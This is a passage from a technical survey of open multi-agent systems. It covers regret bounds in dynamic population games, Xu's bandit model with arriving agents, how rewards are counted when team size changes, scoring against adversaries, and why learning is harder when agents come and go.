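In a dynamic population game, players repeat the same game each round while some leave and others replace them. Departures are random, as described above, but replacements may have any type. One of the paper's examples is a routing game, in which each player picks a route through a road network and each road becomes slower as more players use it. A player's type is its starting point and destination. Players are not told when others arrive. After each round, a player learns only how long each of its routes would have taken.

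The theorems bound how far the players' total cost can be from the lowest possible total when each player acts in its own interest. They need three conditions, and the first is that all players learn reasonably well. A player's regret is its total cost minus the total cost of the best single action in hindsight. Regret over the whole game is too weak a measure when the population changes. Suppose the north road has a cost of 0 in each of the first 50 rounds and 1 in each of the next 50, while the south road has the opposite. Always going north and always going south both have a total cost of 50, so a driver who always goes north has no regret over the 100 rounds. But the driver's regret over the last 50 rounds alone is 50. Lykouris and colleagues therefore require low adaptive regret, which means low regret over every long enough stretch of rounds. Suitable algorithms achieve this by giving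 less weight to the distant past.

The second condition concerns the game. Let $C(s)$ be the total cost when the players act according to $s$, and let $x$ be some good solution, such as an efficient assignment of players to routes. The game is smooth, with parameters $\lambda$ and $\mu$, if the following holds. Let each player in turn consider switching to its own part of $x$ while the others carry on with $s$. The costs they would face must add up to at most

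$$\lambda\, C(x) + \mu\, C(s) .$$

If no player would gain by switching, $C(s)$ cannot exceed this sum, and rearranging gives $C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} C(x)$. In routing games where delay rises linearly with traffic, $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, so the total delay with selfish players is at most 2.5 times the optimum.

The third condition is that some good solution changes little for each player over time. The best solution may change too much. Suppose bidder 1 would accept item a or b, bidder 2 would accept b or c, and bidder 3 would accept c or d, and they hold a, b and c. A new bidder arrives who wants only a. To serve all four, every incumbent has to move along by one item. If the incumbents keep what they have, the newcomer gets nothing, but three of the four bidders are still satisfied. When every item is worth either nothing or one unit to a bidder, this kind of greedy assignment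 always achieves at least half the best total. For other games, Lykouris and colleagues get stable solutions from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any one person's data can influence a published result. If changing one player's data hardly affects the solution for the others, replacing that player hardly affects it either.

Together, the conditions give the main theorem. Over $T$ rounds with $n$ players,

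$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[C(s^t)] \le \frac{\lambda\alpha}{1-\mu} \sum_t \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{OPT}_t] + \frac{n}{1-\mu}\, C_R \sqrt{T (k+1) \ln (NT)} .$$

Here $\mathrm{OPT}_t$ is the lowest possible cost in round $t$, $\alpha$ measures how far the stable solution's cost exceeds it, $N$ is the number of actions, and $C_R$ is a constant below 2 that depends on the learning algorithm. Turnover enters through $k$, the average number of times a place in the game changes its type or its part of the solution. The proof adds up each player's regret over the stretches between changes, so more frequent changes mean more regret.

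Suppose the group of 50 with $p = 0.02$ chooses among ten routes for 10,000 rounds, and every replacement brings a new type. Then $k$ is at least 200. With $C_R = 1$ and costs between 0 and 1, the second term is about 0.72 per player per round, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at that turnover. If a stay lasts 5,000 rounds instead of 50, the term can fall to about 0.09.

Lykouris and colleagues stress how much turnover their results allow as the number of players $n$ grows. In their results, $p$ needs to shrink only with powers of the logarithm of $n$, and in some auctions the limit does not depend on the number of bidders. If the system instead announced every change and the players restarted their learning each time, they would need long periods without any change, so $p$ would have to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. In the group of 50, they would restart about every one and a half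 rounds.

The constants are much more restrictive. Take an auction of ten items in which each bidder wants one item, all ten items sell every round, and the smallest positive value is a tenth of the largest. The paper's explicit condition guarantees about a fifth of the best possible welfare only if $p$ is at most roughly one in a billion, assuming $C_R = 1$ and suitably fine bid steps. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real market may do well with far higher turnover. The theorem is better evidence of how the limit scales with the number of players than of how much turnover a particular group can tolerate.

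Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, improved on these results by relaxing what the players have to achieve. A player's cost only has to be close to a small multiple of the benchmark's cost:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,(\text{player's cost}) \le (\text{benchmark's cost}) + (1+K)\,\frac{A}{\epsilon} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of times the benchmark changes and $A$ depends on the learning algorithm. Simple algorithms meet this condition. One is a variant of Hedge, a method that picks actions at random and favours those that have cost less so far. The variant adds a little noise, so that no action's probability falls too close to zero and a previously bad action can recover when conditions change. It has $A = 2\log(dT)$, where $d$ is the number of actions. Its memory use also does not grow with the number of rounds, unlike that of the algorithm in the earlier paper.

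When the error has to be small, the later theorem allows more turnover than the earlier one. Its error grows in proportion to the number of changes rather than to the square root of that number, so cutting turnover to a quarter cuts the error to about a quarter instead of about half. But its guarantee is a slightly worse multiple of the optimum. In the routing game, $\epsilon = 0.05$ raises the multiple from 2.5 to about 2.7.

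### When an arrival changes the best option

The objective in Xu's model is to do what is best for everyone present, whereas each player in a dynamic population game pursues its own interest. Xu's model also specifies what an entrant knows. It is a bandit problem, in which the agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards and learn only about the options they try. Xu reports that earlier work on open groups either drew the agents from a fixed pool of bounded size or assumed that all agents value the options equally. The new model drops both assumptions and allows almost any pattern of arrivals and departures.

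Let $\mu_m^i$ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that agent $m$ gets from option $i$. The value of an option to the group is the sum over the agents present:

$$V_t(i) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_t} \mu_m^i ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the active set in round $t$. Suppose two robots have to share a water source. Each values the lake at 0.6 and the river at 0.5, so the totals are 1.2 and 1.0 and the lake is better. A third robot arrives that values the lake at 0.1 and the river at 0.9. The totals become 1.3 and 1.9, and now the river is better, although nothing has changed for the first two robots.

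Xu calls the system stable in a round if the best option is the same as in the round before. This arrival breaks stability. With nine or more such incumbents, the lake would remain the best option, because each incumbent adds 0.1 to its lead and the newcomer subtracts 0.8.

The group also has to find out what the newcomer wants. Xu assumes that each entrant arrives with an estimate of its own rewards, perhaps from earlier training or from agents like it. The entry error is the largest gap between this estimate and the entrant's true reward for any option. If the third robot copies its estimates from the incumbents, it is wrong by 0.5 about the lake and by 0.4 about the river, so its entry error is 0.5. The group then expects totals of 1.8 for the lake and 1.5 for the river, so it goes to the lake. The true totals are 1.3 and 1.9, so it loses 0.6 in that round. Regret in this model is the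 sum of these losses over all rounds. Xu also defines a per-head version, which divides each round's loss by the number of agents present.

Xu's first algorithm requires an upper limit $\bar{P}_m$ on each agent's entry error. For each agent and option, it uses the entry estimate until the agent's own experience gives a more reliable one. It then adds up the agents' estimates for each option, raises the totals of uncertain options, and has every agent choose the option with the highest total. With two options and a failure probability of 5%, the third agent to arrive needs 46 observations of an option before the algorithm replaces an entry estimate whose error limit is 0.4, and many agents will have left by then.

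Xu proves a limit on regret over $T$ rounds that holds with high probability and has two parts. One is the cost of deciding before the newcomers have any experience. It is twice the sum of the error limits $\bar{P}_m$ of all the agents that arrive during those rounds. The other is the cost of learning about each agent afterwards. An agent that stays for $L_m$ rounds after its first adds twice the smaller of

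$$L_m \bar{P}_m \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{2 L_m K \Lambda_m} + K \bar{P}_m ,$$

where $K$ is now the number of options and $\Lambda_m$ grows only logarithmically with the length of the stay. For a short stay the smaller amount is simply the error limit times the length of the stay.

In the earlier example, the population settles near 20, with two arrivals per round and an average stay of ten rounds. If the error limit is 0.4, the bound is about 16 per round, which is not very informative because the group can lose at most 20. If the limit is 0.05, the bound is 2 per round, or 0.1 per agent. Neither bound falls over time, because new agents keep replacing the ones the group has learned about.

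Xu shows that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Suppose that in each round a coin toss decides which of two options all the newcomers want, and they leave after one round. Their entry estimates are the same either way, so the group can only guess, and on average it loses half the sum of the entry errors. The example is extreme, but short stays and uninformative estimates would cause similar problems in a real group.

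Regret stops growing if, from some round on, one option's average reward per agent exceeds every other option's by at least $\Delta$ and the group's uncertainty per agent stays below $\Delta/4$. The algorithm then always chooses that option, so the regret per agent is at most the number of rounds before that round.

To show when this happens, Xu uses the middle strength of assumption. Each agent's rewards come independently from one fixed distribution, which the group need not know, and nobody leaves. As the population grows, its average approaches that of the distribution, and a few newcomers can no longer change which option is best. With steady growth and small enough entry errors, regret per agent grows only with the logarithm of $T$. If the best of two options is ahead by 0.2 in the distribution, and its lead in the group's average must stay at or above 0.1 throughout 10,000 rounds,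 Xu's condition requires about 2,900 agents. At two arrivals per round, reaching that number takes over 1,400 rounds. If entry errors do not shrink over time, they must also stay below 0.025. Because the result assumes that nobody leaves, it does not cover a fire line where robots come and go.

A second method does not need accurate entry estimates because it uses each entrant's visible features. The group learns how features relate to preferences, so it does not have to learn about each newcomer separately. If robots with similar equipment have similar preferences, for example, observations of one robot help to predict the preferences of the next, even after the first has left. The method assumes that the group sees the relevant features on arrival and that rewards depend on them in a fixed and sufficiently smooth way. Under these assumptions, if the population stays bounded, the average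 regret per round tends to zero even though agents keep arriving. Xu reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft the paper's proofs, which were then revised independently.

The models answer the questions from the start of the section quite differently:

| | Dynamic population game | Yang and colleagues' location model | Xu's bandit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | One for each departure | Poisson, at each location | Almost any pattern |
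| Types | Arbitrary within the rules of the game | All agents alike | Any average rewards from 0 to 1 |
| What an entrant knows | Nothing in particular, but it must learn well | The demand and the number of agents at its location | An estimate of its own rewards, with a known limit on the error |
| Length of stay | Random, 1/p rounds on average | Random, and partly the agent's choice | Any |
| Do incumbents see the arrival? | No | They see how many agents are present | Yes |
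| Does turnover depend on the agents' conduct? | No | Yes | The model has no rule for this |

### Why an arbitrary type is not arbitrary behaviour

The theorems about dynamic population games do not cover saboteurs, because they assume that every player, including each new one, keeps its own regret low. A replacement may have any type, even one chosen by an opponent, but its type determines only what it wants and which actions it has.

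Suppose seven trucks have to cross a bridge that delays each truck by 0.1 times the number of trucks on it, so each is delayed by 0.7. An eighth truck could take an empty track with a delay of 0.2, but it crosses the bridge to slow the others down. All eight are now delayed by 0.8. The eighth truck could have reduced its own delay by 0.6 in every round, so its regret is 60 after 100 rounds and grows for as long as it continues. Requiring agents to have low adaptive regret therefore rules out sustained sabotage of this kind.

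The modeller also can't solve this problem by giving the truck a type that enjoys delays to others, because a player's cost in a routing game is the delay on its own route, and its type determines only which routes it can use. Similarly, a bidder in the auctions may value the items in any permitted way, but it doesn't gain from another bidder's loss.

The proof for routing games still works if a few players are saboteurs. It adds up the players' regrets, and no player's regret can exceed 1 per round because costs lie between 0 and 1. With linear delays, each saboteur therefore raises the bound on total cost by at most 1.5 per round. This holds only if the other players keep learning well and the saboteurs do nothing but choose routes, since the game doesn't include actions such as blowing up a bridge.

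In Xu's model an entrant can have any preferences, but the group must know them to within the stated error and see the rewards the entrant receives. Suppose the third robot values the lake at 0.6 and the river at 0.5, just like the incumbents, but reports 0.1 and 0.9. The river then has the higher reported total, 1.9 to 1.3, although the lake has the higher true total, 1.8 to 1.5. If the group believes the report, it chooses the river, the two incumbents get 1.0 between them instead of 1.2 in every round, and the bound on regret no longer applies.

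## How should reward be counted when the number of agents changes?

In Xu's bandit model, the group picks the option with the highest total for everyone present, so a robot that has just arrived counts as much as one present from the start. A designer could count reward differently. The total return adds up the returns of all agents that take part in an episode, and the per-head return divides this total by the number of agents. The incumbents-only return leaves out the entrants. Since an entrant becomes an incumbent as soon as another agent joins, the simplest version counts only the founders, the agents present at the start.

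In a closed team with a shared reward, the per-head, total and incumbents-only returns all lead to the same best policy. If each of $n$ agents receives the reward $r_t$ at step $t$, each has the return $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The per-head return is $G$. The total is $nG$, and so is the incumbents-only return, because every agent was there from the start. No policy can change $n$, so the policy with the highest $G$ maximizes all three.

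If agents can join, the total becomes

$$\sum_t \gamma^t n_t r_t ,$$

where $n_t$ is the number present at step $t$. A founder that stays throughout still gets $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. When the agents' actions affect $n_t$, a policy can raise the total by earning more per agent or by adding agents, and adding agents may leave each founder with less.

### Two payoff rules

Sharma and colleagues studied this in a version of predator-prey, a standard grid game in which predators cooperate to catch prey. In their version, which is an example of the fluid stochastic game, a predator can also spawn another predator. At each step, every predator present receives the same reward:

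$$\text{payoff} - \frac{c_{\text{spawn}} N_{\text{sp}}}{n} - c_{\text{step}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of predators before the step, $N_{\text{sp}}$ is the number spawned, $c_{\text{spawn}}$ is the penalty for each spawn, and $c_{\text{step}}$ is a small penalty that each agent receives per step. The existing predators split the spawn penalty, so a new predator receives no penalty for its own creation.

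The payoff follows one of two rules. If a capture is worth $P$ and the team makes $N_{\text{cap}}$ captures in the step, each predator receives

- $P N_{\text{cap}}$ under the size-constant rule;
- $P N_{\text{cap}} / n$ under the size-inverse rule.

Under the size-constant rule, each predator gets the full reward for every capture, so a capture adds more to the total in a larger team. Under the size-inverse rule, the predators share a single reward. (An equal split also gives several shares to an owner who enters several agents.)

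Suppose a capture is worth 5, there is no step cost, and the size-inverse rule applies. Two predators working alone make 10 captures and earn 50, or 25 each. If they spawn two more at the start, at a cost of 10 each, the four make 16 captures, worth 80. Subtracting the spawning cost of 20 leaves a total of 60, which is 10 more than before, but the average return per predator falls from 25 to 15. Each newcomer gets 20 from the captures. Each founder also gets 20 but loses 10 for the spawns, so its return falls from 25 to 10.

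The captures that the team of four needs for spawning to pay off depend on both the rule and the measure:

| | Total return | Per-head return | Founders' return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-inverse rule | 15 | 25 | 29 |
| Size-constant rule | 7 | 12 | 13 |

The 7 captures in the bottom row are odd, because two predators alone would have caught 10. Under the size-constant rule, four predators that make 7 captures receive 35 each, or 140 in total, which leaves 120 after the spawning cost. The original two would have received 50 each, or 100 in total. The total reward rises even though the team catches fewer prey, because the rule counts each capture once for every predator present. A designer who wants the team to catch more prey should therefore not maximise total reward under this rule.

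### What the predators learned

The main experiment has 42 prey on a 21-by-21 grid. Two predators must be next to the same prey to catch it. The prey stay put or move at random, but never step within a predator's reach. Episodes start with two predators, allow at most ten, and last up to 100 steps. The reward for a capture is 5, and the step penalty is 0.01. Each predator sees the area around it and knows how many predators and prey there are.

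Sharma and colleagues compared methods that maximise each agent's own return with methods that aim to maximise the team's total return. In independent Q-learning and PPO, two standard methods, each agent learns from its own reward. Value decomposition learns a value for each agent and trains the sum of these values to predict the total return.

Under the size-inverse rule, with a spawning cost of 10, the per-agent learners were discouraged from spawning, while value decomposition settled near six agents. The two differ because a founder can earn more in a small team even when a larger team earns more in total. If six predators caught all 42 prey, each would receive 35. If the team had grown from two agents, one at a time, before making any captures, a founder's share of the cost would be 10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 13, which leaves about 22. A founder in a team of two that caught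 only nine prey would receive 22.5. After spawning costs, the total would be 170 for the team of six and 45 for the pair.

Sharma and colleagues report that, under the size-constant rule with a spawning cost of 50, growing to ten agents was still best for each agent as well as for the total. Value decomposition and a version of PPO that pools the agents' information during training found this easily, but independent Q-learning and ordinary PPO did not. The objective of these last two methods also favoured growth, so they fell short because they failed to learn it.

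The comparison scores every method by total return, averaged over five training runs. This suits value decomposition, which trains for that total. A pair of per-agent learners that does not spawn under the size-inverse rule scores low, but it may still be maximising its own objective.

The measures can agree again when an entrant makes something new possible. In the paper's PuddleBridge game, one agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a wall. It can walk through a gate if the gate is open, but otherwise it has to cross puddles, which requires a second agent to stand on. The goal is worth 10, shared equally, and spawning an agent subtracts 1 from the spawner's reward. With the gate closed, spawning a partner raises the founder's return from 0 to 4 and the total from 0 to 9, before step penalties. With the gate open, it would lower both. The agents learned to spawn only when the gate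 was closed.

The type of entrant matters too. In another of the games, agents have levels and can collect a food item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Agents of levels 1 and 2 face items of levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each new agent inherits its parent's level. If the level-2 agent spawns, the team's levels add up to 5 and it can collect every item. If the level-1 agent spawns instead, the team gives up just as much, but its levels add up to only 4, so it can't collect the level-5 item. PPO and value decomposition both learned to add exactly one level-2 agent.

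### Whether an entrant's reward counts

In the last section, two robots preferred a lake to a river, and a third arrived that strongly preferred the river. Under Xu's rule, all three go to the river, because their total reward is 1.9 there and 1.3 at the lake. If only the two founders' rewards counted, the group would stay at the lake, where the founders get a total of 1.2 instead of 1.0. Counting everyone seems right for three equal partners, but counting only the founders might suit a company that brings in a contractor's robot for a day.

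A designer can also count entrants at a reduced rate. *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023) models an organisation in which a manager can hire and fire employees. The manager's reward is a part that depends on the sum of everyone's individual rewards, plus a group reward, minus 1 for each hire. The experiments multiply the individual part by $0.9^{E-1}$, where $E$ is the number of employees, so that extra staff bring diminishing returns. Two of the four learning methods tested found good policies, and both learned to hire eight employees, the best number under this reward.

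The designer has largely chosen that number in advance. If each employee adds one unit to the individual part, it comes to $E \times 0.9^{E-1}$, which is 3.83 for eight employees and peaks at 3.87 for nine or ten. The ninth employee adds so little that a hiring cost can easily make eight the best choice. With 0.8 in place of 0.9, the peak would be at four or five employees. This kind of experiment shows whether agents can find the best size for a given reward, but how sensible that size is depends on the reward.

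### What a departing agent is owed

In He and colleagues' model, hiring, firing and resigning all carry an individual reward of zero. An employee who leaves receives no later reward, even for work already done. Suppose a robot on the fire line empties its tank onto a large fire and leaves to refill, and the fire goes out two steps later. If only the agents present share the reward of 10, this robot gets nothing. An agent that learns from its own return would have a reason to save its water.

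The designer could keep giving the robot its share of the reward while it is away, but then a robot could leave immediately and still benefit from the others' work. Giving the robot a single reward when it leaves, based on how much it has improved the team's expected future return, would avoid this but requires estimating that return. If all agents learn from the total return, the designer doesn't have to decide the robot's share, because the reward of 10 counts in full whichever agents are present. The agents must then work out whose action earned the reward, which is the credit assignment problem.

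A team can also raise its per-head return by expelling members. Four predators that make 16 captures earn 80, or 20 each. If they expel one and then make only 13 captures, they earn 65, or 21.67 each. The per-head return rises because the expelled predator added only three captures, fewer than the average of four. Under the total return, the team would keep any member whose presence raises the total.

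The size-inverse rule also creates a timing problem. It divides each reward among the agents present before that step, so three predators each get a larger share if a fourth helps corner the prey but leaves just before the capture. This could not happen in the fluid-agent experiments, where agents never leave. A designer who extends those games to let agents leave could divide the reward among all the agents that recently helped.

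### Comparing episodes with different populations

Xu's regret can be a total or an amount per head, which Xu calls normalised regret. Let $\bar V_t(i)$ be the average value of option $i$ to the agents present in round $t$, $i_t^*$ the best option, and $M_t$ the number of agents. If all agents choose the same option $a_t$, total regret and normalised regret over $T$ rounds are

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t \left[\bar V_t(i_t^*) - \bar V_t(a_t)\right], \qquad \bar R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\bar V_t(i_t^*) - \bar V_t(a_t)\right] .$$

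Xu's agents choose among options after the group has assembled, so every option's total reward in a round is divided by the same number of agents, $M_t$. The total and the per-head reward therefore have the same best option in every round. In predator-prey, they could rank options differently because spawning changes the number of agents to divide by.

The two regrets can still rank two learners differently. Suppose a group has 10 members for 50 rounds and then 100 members for 50 rounds. Under learner A, each member loses 0.1 in each of the first 50 rounds and nothing afterwards. Under learner B, each member loses 0.1 in each of ten later rounds and nothing in the others. A has the lower total regret (50 against 100), but B has the lower normalised regret (1 against 5). The rankings differ because total regret gives every agent's loss in a round the same weight, while normalised regret gives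 every round the same weight.

The difference also affects how informative a guarantee is. If Xu's algorithm always chooses the best option from round 101 onwards, normalised regret is at most 100, and total regret is at most the sum of the group's sizes over the first 100 rounds. That sum is 12,100 if the group starts at 20 and gains two members per round, and 103,000 if it gains 20 per round instead. The bound on normalised regret is 100 in both cases, although far more agents may have suffered from the early mistakes in the second. For a service with paying users, total regret is probably the better measure of the damage.

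Episodes can also differ in how much reward is available. Sharma and colleagues trained fixed teams of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 predators and one team that could choose its size, all with value decomposition and the size-inverse rule. Each episode had 20, 40, 60 or 80 prey. The fixed teams had not lost any reward for spawning, so Sharma and colleagues afterwards subtracted 10 from their reward for each predator beyond the second. A team of ten therefore loses 80, whether captures are worth at most 100, as with 20 prey, or at most 400, as with 80 prey.

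For each number of prey, they then scaled the returns by the best fixed team's result to compare the teams' efficiency. Small fixed teams did nearly as well as possible when prey were scarce but fell behind when prey were plentiful, and large ones did the opposite. The team that chose its own size was competitive with the best fixed team for every number of prey. Its task was harder because it also had to learn when to spawn, so this is fairly good evidence that a team can learn to match its size to the work. The evidence covers only cooperative agents that spawn copies of themselves.

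A larger team also takes more actions in the same time. *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2025), in which agents edit the tiles of a game level, controls for this by giving teams and single agents the same total number of actions. Teams then earned about as much reward as single agents, and more on maps with unfamiliar shapes. In a second comparison, which also equalized the number of times the program calculated a reward, teams did slightly worse on familiar maps but still better on unfamiliar ones. Holding actions equal fairly compares how well agents use their moves, but it would hide the advantage of a larger team on a fire line, where more robots are sent in order to finish sooner.

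### When some of the agents are adversaries

Fujimoto and colleagues asked for a reward function that accounts for the number and types of adversaries. The total return as defined so far does not. If an adversary takes 8 from a team that would have earned 50, the team has 42 and the adversary has 8, so the total is still 50. If the adversary destroyed the 8 instead, the total would fall to 42, even though the team has 42 in both cases.

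The obvious remedy is to leave adversaries out of the sum. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) does this, for two reasons, in a model where each computer can be protected against a virus at a cost. If malicious players' costs counted, a malicious player could make the group's result as bad as it liked by running up its own costs. There is also no particular reason why those costs should matter to the system.

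In their model, protection costs 1 and infection costs $L$. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all unprotected computers connected to it. Suppose five computers stand in a row, $L$ is 2, and only the middle one has protection. The others form two pairs, so each has a 2/5 chance of infection and an expected cost of 0.8. None of the five can reduce its expected cost by changing its choice. Now suppose the middle computer is malicious and only claims to have protection. The virus will reach all five wherever it starts, so the cost to each honest computer rises from 0.8 to 2, and the total for the four rises from 3.2 to 8.

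Leaving adversaries out also changes the number of agents in the sum. If the middle computer were malicious but did install the protection, the counted cost would fall from 4.2 to 3.2, with nobody better off. An average over the honest players reduces this problem. Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, uses such an average for games in which players choose routes or other shared resources and each player $u$ is malicious with a known probability $p_u$. If $C_u$ is the expected delay of player $u$ when it is selfish, the group's cost is

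$$\frac{\sum_u (1-p_u)\, C_u}{\sum_u (1-p_u)} .$$

Suppose two drivers have delays of 0.4 and 0.7, and only the second might be malicious, with a probability of 0.5. Weighting each delay by the probability that the driver is not malicious gives an average of (0.4 + 0.35)/1.5 = 0.5. This rule doesn't require anyone to declare the second driver an adversary, but someone still has to supply the probability that it is malicious.

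The designer of a simulation knows which agents are adversaries because the designer put them there, but in a deployed system someone must decide which agents are adversaries, and that decision affects the score. If a team can label its own members, it can raise its average by labelling the clumsy ones as adversaries. Counting only the founders' reward avoids the need to label entrants, but it ignores what benign entrants gain, and a founder may turn out to be under an attacker's control.

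Researchers have also proposed measures of how harm grows with the number of adversaries. Moscibroda and colleagues use the ratio of the honest players' cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible cost without malicious players. The price of malice is this ratio with $b$ malicious players divided by the same ratio with none. Gairing uses a similar measure based on the expected number of malicious players, and shows that malice can sometimes reduce the cost of the worst equilibrium. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (2009) instead measures how malicious players change the best achievable outcome, which is closer to what an evaluator needs to tell how much of a loss the team could have avoided.

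### Scoring a team against what it faced

A team's raw return, its return relative to what was achievable and its worst-case score can each favour a different policy. Suppose the best achievable team return is 50 with no saboteurs, 30 with one and 10 with two. Three policies, with invented results, might do as follows:

| | No saboteurs | One saboteur | Two saboteurs | Average return | Lowest return | Largest shortfall |
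|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 18 | 4 | 24.0 | 4 | 12 |
| Careful | 43 | 24 | 3 | 23.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Defensive | 30 | 22 | 9 | 20.3 | 9 | 20 |

The trusting policy has the highest average, the defensive policy has the best worst case, and the careful policy never falls more than 7 short of what was achievable. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, define all three measures for agents that meet unfamiliar partners. They average the return over the learner's own copies only, so the partners' rewards don't count. They recommend judging a policy by its lowest return when a result below some threshold would be unacceptable, as in surgery, and by its largest shortfall, or worst-case regret, when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than necessary. They assume that partners at least partly share the learner's goals, but the definitions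 also work with saboteurs.

The average reward depends on how often saboteurs are present. The table gives equal weight to encounters with none, one and two. If there are none 30% of the time, one 60% and two 10%, the careful policy averages 27.6 and the trusting one 26.2. A designer therefore needs to know the distribution of adversaries, which is Fujimoto and colleagues' first requirement, before a reward averaged over encounters can meet their third.

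Subtracting what was achievable does not by itself change which policy is best on average. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, show this for a fixed set of teammates who appear with fixed probabilities. They define cooperative regret as the return that the best partner for those teammates would get, minus the learner's return. The best partner's return does not depend on the learner, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. In the table, the trusting, careful and defensive policies have average shortfalls of 6, 6.7 and 9.7, which rank them the same way as their average returns. Dividing by what was achievable instead puts the defensive policy first, with an average of 74%, compared with 67% for the trusting policy and 65% for the careful one.

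The relative score is most useful for comparing teams that faced different opposition. In the earlier example, one team saved half the forest despite two saboteurs and another saved two thirds with none. If the first team could have saved at most 60% of the forest and the second at most 95%, their relative scores are 83% and 70%.

A different weakness of a worst-case score is that it can't rank policies if the possible adversaries include one that holds every policy to the same lowest return. Every policy has zero regret against that adversary, so worst-case regret can still distinguish between them.

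But regret can count losses that nobody could have avoided. Wang and colleagues describe two agents that each pick one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible teammate always picks the first object and another always picks the second. An agent that does not know which teammate it has must have positive regret with at least one. An adversary can exploit this. Suppose an entrant helps only partners that signal to it by waiting exactly two steps when they meet, and otherwise wastes its water. The best achievable return with this entrant is high, because the best partner would know to wait. Incumbents that have never seen the signal have large regret, though they may have done as well as anyone could with what they knew.

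Wang and colleagues use regret to generate training partners, but restrict it to exclude teammates that become uncooperative in situations the learner reaches. They argue that an agent is unlikely to meet such teammates, which is reasonable for ordinary teamwork. But these teammates are a real threat when saboteurs may join. A fairer benchmark would then be the best return a team could get without knowing in advance whom it will meet.

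A relative score also creates a bad incentive if the team helps to decide who joins. The defensive policy falls 20 short of the best achievable return with no saboteurs, but only 1 short with two. A team using this policy could therefore minimise its shortfall by letting both saboteurs in, even though its return would drop from 30 to 9. For decisions about whom to admit or expel, the reward should be the incumbents' raw return, not adjusted for the adversaries they let in.

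## Why is learning harder when agents come and go?

An agent learns by comparing what it expected from an action with what it got. This works well if the same action in the same situation keeps giving similar results. When agents join or leave the group, the change disrupts both this comparison and the neural networks that most current agents learn with.

### The value of an action depends on who is there

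Many methods learn a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. On the fire line, the large fire is worth 10 but needs two robots, and the small one is worth 3. Suppose robot 2 has been at the large fire 60% of the time, so robot 1 has learned a value of 6 for going there. Robot 2 then starts leaving more often and is there only 20% of the time. The true value is now 2, and robot 1 should switch to the small fire. If each new result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that result, robot 1 needs about 14 more attempts before its estimate falls below 3. To robot 1, the environment is non-stationary, meaning its rules seem to change.

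If robot 1 can see whether robot 2 is present, it can learn a separate value for each case, and departures no longer make either value out of date. But the agents that are present can also change their behaviour. As He and colleagues point out, a new agent may know nothing and start by exploring, or may arrive already trained. An entrant that picks among three actions at random goes to the large fire a third of the time, which makes that fire worth 3.3 to robot 1. Once the entrant has learned to go there nine times in ten, the fire is worth 9.

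Stored experience also goes out of date. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network, learns repeatedly from stored past steps. Steps recorded while robot 2 was on the team will keep raising the estimated value of fighting the large fire after robot 2 has left.

### Inputs and joint actions change size

A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. If three numbers describe each robot (its row, column and suppressant level), a network for three robots has nine inputs and no place for a fourth robot. Designers usually solve this by padding, which means reserving inputs for the largest team expected and filling the unused ones with a placeholder such as −1. The available actions also change when fires appear and go out, so designers give the network a fixed list of actions and mask the unavailable ones, which prevents the policy from choosing them.

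Padding requires a maximum population, as the formal models do. It also makes the order of the robots matter. The network has separate weights for slot 2 and slot 3, so what it learns about a partner in one slot may not carry over when that partner appears in the other. The weights for a slot that is usually empty get little training. The next section describes some architectures that avoid fixed slots.

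A method that learns a value for every joint action has a further problem. If each robot has three actions, three robots have 27 joint actions and ten have 59,049. He and colleagues reduce this number in environments where only the count of agents choosing each action matters, which leaves 66 possibilities for ten robots. Counts are not enough if it matters which robot does what, for instance because an entrant carries less water than the others.

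### Credit goes astray when a partner leaves

An agent's departure affects both the temporal part of credit assignment, finding which earlier action led to a reward, and the structural part, finding which agent contributed. According to *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several well-known methods for dividing credit among agents may not suit rare or delayed rewards.

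Q-learning handles the temporal part with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right] .$$

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much this error changes the estimate.

Suppose the large fire now takes two steps of spraying by two robots, gives a reward of 10 after the second step, and burns out if either robot stops. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Robot 1 has learned from long practice with robot 2 that spraying the half-extinguished fire is worth 10, and that starting on the full fire is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. This time robot 2 leaves after the first step, and robot 1 does not notice.

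1. After the first step the reward is 0 and the next action still seems to be worth 10. The error is 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, so nothing changes.
2. Robot 1 sprays alone, the fire burns out, and the reward is 0. The error is −10, and the value of spraying the half-extinguished fire falls from 10 to 5.
3. At the next large fire, robot 2 stays for both steps. After the first, the error is 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5, so the value of starting on a full fire falls from 9 to 6.75, even though the robots go on to put this one out.

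Robot 1 now undervalues two sensible actions because its partner left once. If it had detected the departure, it would have been in a different state, alone with a half-extinguished fire, where its best option might be the small fire, worth 3. The first error would then have been 0.9 × 3 − 9 = −6.3, and the value of starting would have dropped immediately to 5.85.

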